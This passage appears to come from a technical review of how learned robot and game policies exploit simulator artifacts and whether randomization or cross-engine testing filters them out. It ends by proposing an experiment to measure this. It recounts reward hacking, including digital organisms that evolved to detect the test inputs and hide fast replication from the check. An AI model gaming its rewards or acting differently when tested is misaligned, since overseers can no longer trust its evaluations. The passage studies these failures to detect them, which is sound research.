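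Box surfing works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground. If it stands on a box and holds on to it, the same force also moves the box. A person standing on a crate could not move it this way, because they would have nothing outside the crate to push against. The exploit depends on the rule for how agents move, so running the game in another physics engine with the same rule would probably not remove it.

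Baker and colleagues also varied how much of the game was random. They counted six stages of strategy, and box surfing is the fifth.

| What stayed random | Stages reached |
|---|---|
| Team size, number and shape of boxes, starting positions, walls | 6 |
| Starting positions and walls only | 6 |
| Team size, boxes and starting positions, with no inner walls | 4 |
| Starting positions only, with no inner walls | 2 |
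| Nothing | 2 |

Box surfing appeared in the most random games and not in the least random ones. Surfing only became useful after the agents had learned to build shelters and lock ramps, and Baker and colleagues found that varied layouts helped the agents discover those earlier strategies, so the result does not show that randomization favors exploits in general. The exploit survived heavy randomization because none of the varied quantities affected the rule that allowed it. The hiders eventually countered it by locking every box before the seekers could move.

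Other exploits in the same game involved contact more directly. A summary by Packt Hub, a technology site, mentions hiders that used contact physics to remove ramps from the play area and seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp and launched themselves. OpenAI, which published the work, warns that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways. Neither source describes testing a filter against these behaviors.

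### Sliding along walls

The closest thing to a removal test on learned policies is a study of indoor navigation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) trained policies to drive to a given point using a camera in Habitat, a simulator of scanned buildings. By default, an agent that hits a wall in Habitat slides along it, whereas the real robot, a small wheeled machine called LoCoBot, stops when its bumper touches something. The policies learned to take shortcuts by driving into obstacles and sliding around them, which the real robot could not do.

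Kadian and colleagues scored each policy by success weighted by path length:

SPL = average of S · ℓ / max(p, ℓ),

where S is 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, ℓ is the length of the shortest path and p the length of the path it took. Habitat measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, even if the agent had slid around a corner in between. A path could therefore appear to pass through a wall.

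They trained nine policies, using three kinds of visual input and three training setups, and tested each with sliding on and off. Some setups added noise to the robot's movements, based on measurements of a real LoCoBot. The table gives averages over the three kinds of input, calculated from their published scores. The simulated tests took place in scanned homes and offices, and the real ones in a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles.

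| Training | SPL, sliding allowed | SPL, sliding off | Loss | SPL on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding allowed, no noise | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| No sliding, half noise | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| No sliding, full noise | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The policies that trained with sliding lost 44% of their score when it was switched off. This figure overstates how much they relied on the exploit, because the other policies also lost a good part of their scores, although they had never encountered sliding in training and could not have learned to use it. Sliding helps any agent that bumps into things, since the agent keeps moving instead of getting stuck. Training with sliding added 0.15 to the loss compared with training with half noise, and only 0.04 compared with training with full noise.

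A removal test therefore needs a control group trained without the artifact, or it will count an accidental benefit as a learned exploit. Even here the comparison is imperfect, because every policy Kadian and colleagues trained had sliding, noise, or both.

On the real robot, the three policies trained with sliding did as well on average as the three trained with full noise, and better than those trained with half noise. This is also surprising, because Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding fail disastrously on a real robot. The laboratory room may have offered fewer useful shortcuts. In a simulated copy of that room, switching sliding off lowered the scores of the sliding-trained policies by 0.20, compared with 0.18 for those trained with full noise. A policy can learn an exploit in one set of buildings and still transfer well to a room where the exploit matters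 less.

Switching sliding off made the simulator better at predicting real performance, raising the correlation between success in the simulated room and success in the real one from 0.18 to 0.84 across the nine policies. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) describes later work that switched sliding off from the start so that agents could not use it. Neither project tested randomization as a filter. No policy trained with both sliding and movement noise, so it is unknown whether noise would have discouraged sliding.

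### Rewards and recorded contacts

Recent robot papers tend to prevent suspected exploits instead of documenting them. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions and choose randomization ranges for policies trained in Isaac Gym. Their main text identifies no gait or grasp that relied on a contact artifact. The nearest case is a robot hand that had to spin a cube. The simulator sometimes reported extreme spin speeds, so their instructions to GPT-4 asked for only about 0.25 rad/s. In the resulting reward function, a spin speed ω above this target earns

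0.25 + (1 − e^(0.25 − ω)),

which never exceeds 1.25. A false reading of 100 rad/s thus earns at most five times as much as the target speed. With a reward proportional to speed, it would earn 400 times as much. The formula limits what a policy could gain from the error, but it is no evidence that any policy had learned to cause one.

Ma and colleagues also ran policies on the four-legged Unitree Go1, with a target speed of 2 m/s. When GPT-4 wrote the reward without safety instructions and the policies trained without randomization, the robot did not move forward. When they asked GPT-4 for a steady body and smooth leg movements, the robot averaged 1.21 m/s, still without randomization. Adding randomization over ranges chosen by GPT-4 raised the average to 1.66 m/s, so the change in reward improved transfer more than randomization did. Ma and colleagues explain that a policy can often raise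 its simulated score by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally. The failed policies may have done either, with or without also exploiting false contact.

Their method for choosing ranges could in principle preserve an exploit. It starts with a policy trained without randomization, changes one parameter at a time and records the values at which the policy still succeeds. GPT-4 then chooses ranges within those limits. If the initial policy relied on an artifact that needed a particular friction coefficient, the limits would include only values close to it, and the policy would be retrained only under friction conditions where the artifact still worked. This probably did not happen with friction on the Go1, because the initial policy succeeded over the whole range tested, from 0 to 10.

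*ConCent* (2026) proposes a filter based on contacts from one real demonstration. The method adjusts the shapes used for simulated contact until the simulated object moves as the real one did. Replaying the demonstration then gives an ordered list of contacts. Training rewards the policy for reproducing this sequence, which is meant to keep it from exploiting contacts that never happen in the real world. The filter could also discourage a sound grasp that differs from the demonstrated one.

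### The documented cases together

The table includes one case from an earlier section, in which Dai and colleagues trained a two-legged robot inside a neural network that predicted its motion.

| Behavior | Artifact | Remedy or filter | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmers twitch small body parts | Integration errors add energy | Simulator repair | Removed | Lehman and colleagues |
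| Jumpers knock their own corners together | Faulty collision response | Simulator repair | Removed | Lehman and colleagues |
| Soft robots vibrate along the ground | Overlap during long time steps | Simulator repair | Removed | Lehman and colleagues |
| Game robots walk up walls | Bug in the game engine | Simulator repair | Removed | Lehman and colleagues |
| Aircraft brakes apply an enormous force | The stored force rolls over to zero | None reported | Unknown | Lehman and colleagues |
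| Seekers ride on boxes | Agents can push themselves off the ground | Random layouts | Survived | Baker and colleagues |
| Hiders remove ramps from the play area | Unspecified contact fault | None reported | Unknown | Packt Hub |
| Navigation agents slide around obstacles | Collisions do not stop the agent | Sliding switched off | Removed; randomization untested | Kadian and colleagues |
| A two-legged robot exploits a learned model | Prediction errors | Penalty where versions of the model disagree | Failures fell from 22% to 6% | Dai and colleagues |

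Randomized dynamics removed none of these exploits, and no source reports testing any of them in a second physics engine. The last row comes closest to an ensemble test because the penalty compares several versions of one model. But Dai and colleagues inferred the exploits because failures rose without the penalty, and did not count them separately. The table omits the ejections that Zhou and colleagues traced to PhysX because no policy is known to have learned to use them.

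Two other stories in Lehman and colleagues' collection test randomization, though not of physics. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The program always alternated the two, and the best networks ignored the objects and switched between eating and not eating. Because the exploit depended on this single regularity, the researchers knew exactly what to vary once they had identified it. Randomizing the order removed the exploit.

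Charles Ofria had less success with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. To stop them from evolving faster replication, he tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received the inputs used in the test. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but some organisms evolved to perform the speed-increasing tasks only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by monitoring replication in the normal environment instead of a separate test.

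A cross-engine test could fail in a similar way if engineers use it repeatedly. Training does not reward a policy for passing the test, but an engineer who keeps adjusting the setup until some policy passes selects for passing. Exploits that work in both engines would then become more common among the policies that reach the robot.

### Four ways an exploit can survive

An exploit can survive randomization if the fault lies in code that no randomized parameter affects. Box surfing is an observed example, though Baker and colleagues varied the game's layout, not its dynamics. Zhou and colleagues found a simulator artifact that persisted in a similar way. When they made a can ten times heavier, it still flew out of its basket in PhysX. Nobody has shown a learned contact exploit surviving randomized dynamics for this reason, so for robot policies the claim rests on argument.

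Training or testing in several engines cannot remove an error that all of them share. Most robot simulators treat bodies as rigid, and engineers usually load the same object models into each one. If the model of a mug has a small ridge that the real mug lacks, a gripper could learn to lift the mug by that ridge in MuJoCo, PhysX and Bullet alike. Wall sliding is an artifact that several simulators do share. According to Kadian and colleagues, it is also the default in MINOS and DeepMind Lab and is common in other simulators. Training in an ensemble of these and Habitat would still have rewarded it. No one has trained in such an ensemble, so the claim that exploits survive this way is also untested.

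A shared error need not produce an exploit. Ma and colleagues trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, which Isaac Gym could simulate only as a rigid sphere. The real ball was soft and bouncy, but the robot stayed on it for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, where a loose strap kept it from falling. In the randomized simulation, it averaged 11 seconds.

A policy with memory could also identify its simulator and use whichever exploit works there. Dactyl's memory state correctly predicted the block's relative size in 80% of cases, but no one has observed a robot policy using such information to choose an exploit.

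In the earlier example, a sound gait earned 100 points everywhere, while an exploit earned 150 where it worked and 20 elsewhere. Suppose training is split equally between two engines and the exploit works in one of them. A policy that always uses it averages 85 points, so training favors the sound gait. Now suppose the policy can identify its engine with accuracy a, and uses the exploit only when it appears to be in the right one. Its average is

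½ · [150a + 100(1 − a)] + ½ · [100a + 20(1 − a)] = 60 + 65a.

At 80% accuracy this comes to 112 points, and any accuracy above about 62% is enough to earn more than the sound gait. If the exploit works in only one draw in ten, the required accuracy rises to about 94%. An ensemble of two or three engines is therefore more exposed to this problem than randomization over many draws, unless the policy can recognize the draws very reliably.

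Finally, a controller can come to rely on the noise that was supposed to make it robust, as Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey observed in 1995. For example, a simulated wheeled robot might drive into a corner where its left and right sensors give equal readings. Random sensor errors soon tip it one way or the other, so it never has to learn how to get out. A real robot with steadier sensors could get stuck there. Random torques and pushes carry the same risk because they are present throughout training. A mass or friction coefficient drawn once per episode is harder to exploit this way because it adds no new disturbance during the episode.

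### What the share measures

The suppression share can be written as a formula. If q₀ is the fraction of policies that depend on an exploit without the filter, and q₁ is the fraction with it, then

suppression share = 1 − q₁/q₀.

A negative value would mean that the filter had made exploits more common, for example because policies had learned to rely on its noise.

For a cross-engine test, both fractions must be calculated over all the policies trained. In the example from the first section, the test rejected 8 of 10 exploit-dependent policies and 18 of 90 sound ones. The 2 exploit-dependent policies that passed are 2% of the original 100, which gives the correct share removed, 80%. Using their share of the 74 policies that passed, 2.7%, would give 73% and make the test appear weaker only because it also rejected sound policies.

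Published results rarely give the share of exploits that were removed or the share that survived. The table therefore uses failures in the PolySim experiments of Lei and colleagues as a proxy for exploits. It compares failure rates in MuJoCo for policies trained in one engine with the rate for policies trained in all three.

| Single engine | Failures, single engine (%) | Failures, all three (%) | Reduction (%) |
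|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacSim | 96.4 | 43.6 | 55 |
| Genesis | 87.9 | 43.6 | 50 |
| IsaacGym | 50.0 | 43.6 | 13 |

The same ensemble appears to remove more than half of the failures or about an eighth of them, depending on the baseline. Even with a fair baseline, these figures would not measure the share of exploits removed, because Lei and colleagues did not determine which failures came from exploits.

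The failure rates are compatible with almost any suppression share. Suppose, in round numbers, that failures fall from 50 to 44 in 100 policies. If only 6 of the original failures came from exploits and the ensemble removed exactly those, the suppression share is 100%. It is 12% if all 50 came from exploits, and zero if the 6 that disappeared came from a mismatch in the motors, however many exploits remain. Some exploits may also work in MuJoCo, and these count as successes both before and after.

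None of the studies discussed here directly measures the share of exploits removed. Doing so would require both switching off an artifact and applying a filter to it, with enough separately trained policies to estimate a rate. Kadian and colleagues only switched off an artifact, and Lei and colleagues only applied a filter.

### An experiment to measure it

The experiment needs an artifact that researchers can switch on and off without changing anything else. Candidates include wall sliding in Habitat and the threshold in PhysX 5.3.1. The task must also reward exploiting the artifact. With the PhysX fault, the robot could earn points for getting a can out of a thin-walled basket quickly. The penalties on torque and jerky movement should be the same in every group, and preferably weak, so that they don't remove the exploit before the filters are tested.

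Researchers would then train several groups of policies from many random seeds:

- one with the artifact and no filter;
- one with the artifact and randomized dynamics;
- one with the artifact in one engine of an ensemble;
- a control group with the artifact switched off throughout training.

After training, researchers would run every policy from the same starting positions with the artifact on and off, and record how much its success rate dropped when the artifact was off. They would use the control group to see how large the drop can be when a policy has not learned to use the artifact. A policy would count as exploit-dependent if its drop was larger than that of every control. With 100 controls, a policy that had learned no exploit would meet this criterion about 1% of the time.

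A policy with memory might use an exploit only in some conditions, so one trained on an ensemble of engines should be run in each of them, and one trained with randomization should be run under many draws of the randomized parameters. For a cross-engine test, researchers would run the unfiltered policies in a second engine, without training another group, and count how many of the exploit-dependent ones failed.

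Studies should also report how many policies in each group learned the task without exploiting the simulator. If randomization were so wide that the robot learned nothing, no exploits would appear and the share suppressed would be 100%.

Testing more seeds makes the estimated suppression share more certain. If none of 20 filtered policies depends on the exploit, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, the same limit as for failures in a cross-engine test. If 10 of 20 unfiltered policies depend on it, the estimated suppression share is then 100%, but the true rate without the filter could be as low as 30%. Combining the two limits gives a lower bound of about 54% for the share. With 100 policies in each group and the same proportions, the lower bound rises to about 93%.

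A rare exploit would be much harder to study. If 2 of 20 unfiltered policies used it and none of the filtered ones did, the difference could easily be due to chance, because a useless filter would produce the same split about one time in four. A pilot run should therefore confirm that the unfiltered setup produces the exploit in a large fraction of seeds.

The computation needed for repeated training runs depends mainly on the task. Kadian and colleagues trained each navigation policy for 500 million steps on 64 graphics processors, which makes hundreds of repetitions impractical for most laboratories. Humanoid training can require less computation. At the speeds Lei and colleagues report, 10,000 iterations take about 6 hours in IsaacGym and 14 hours in all three simulators. Training 20 policies with each setup on one motion would take about 400 hours on their hardware, not counting the control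 group.
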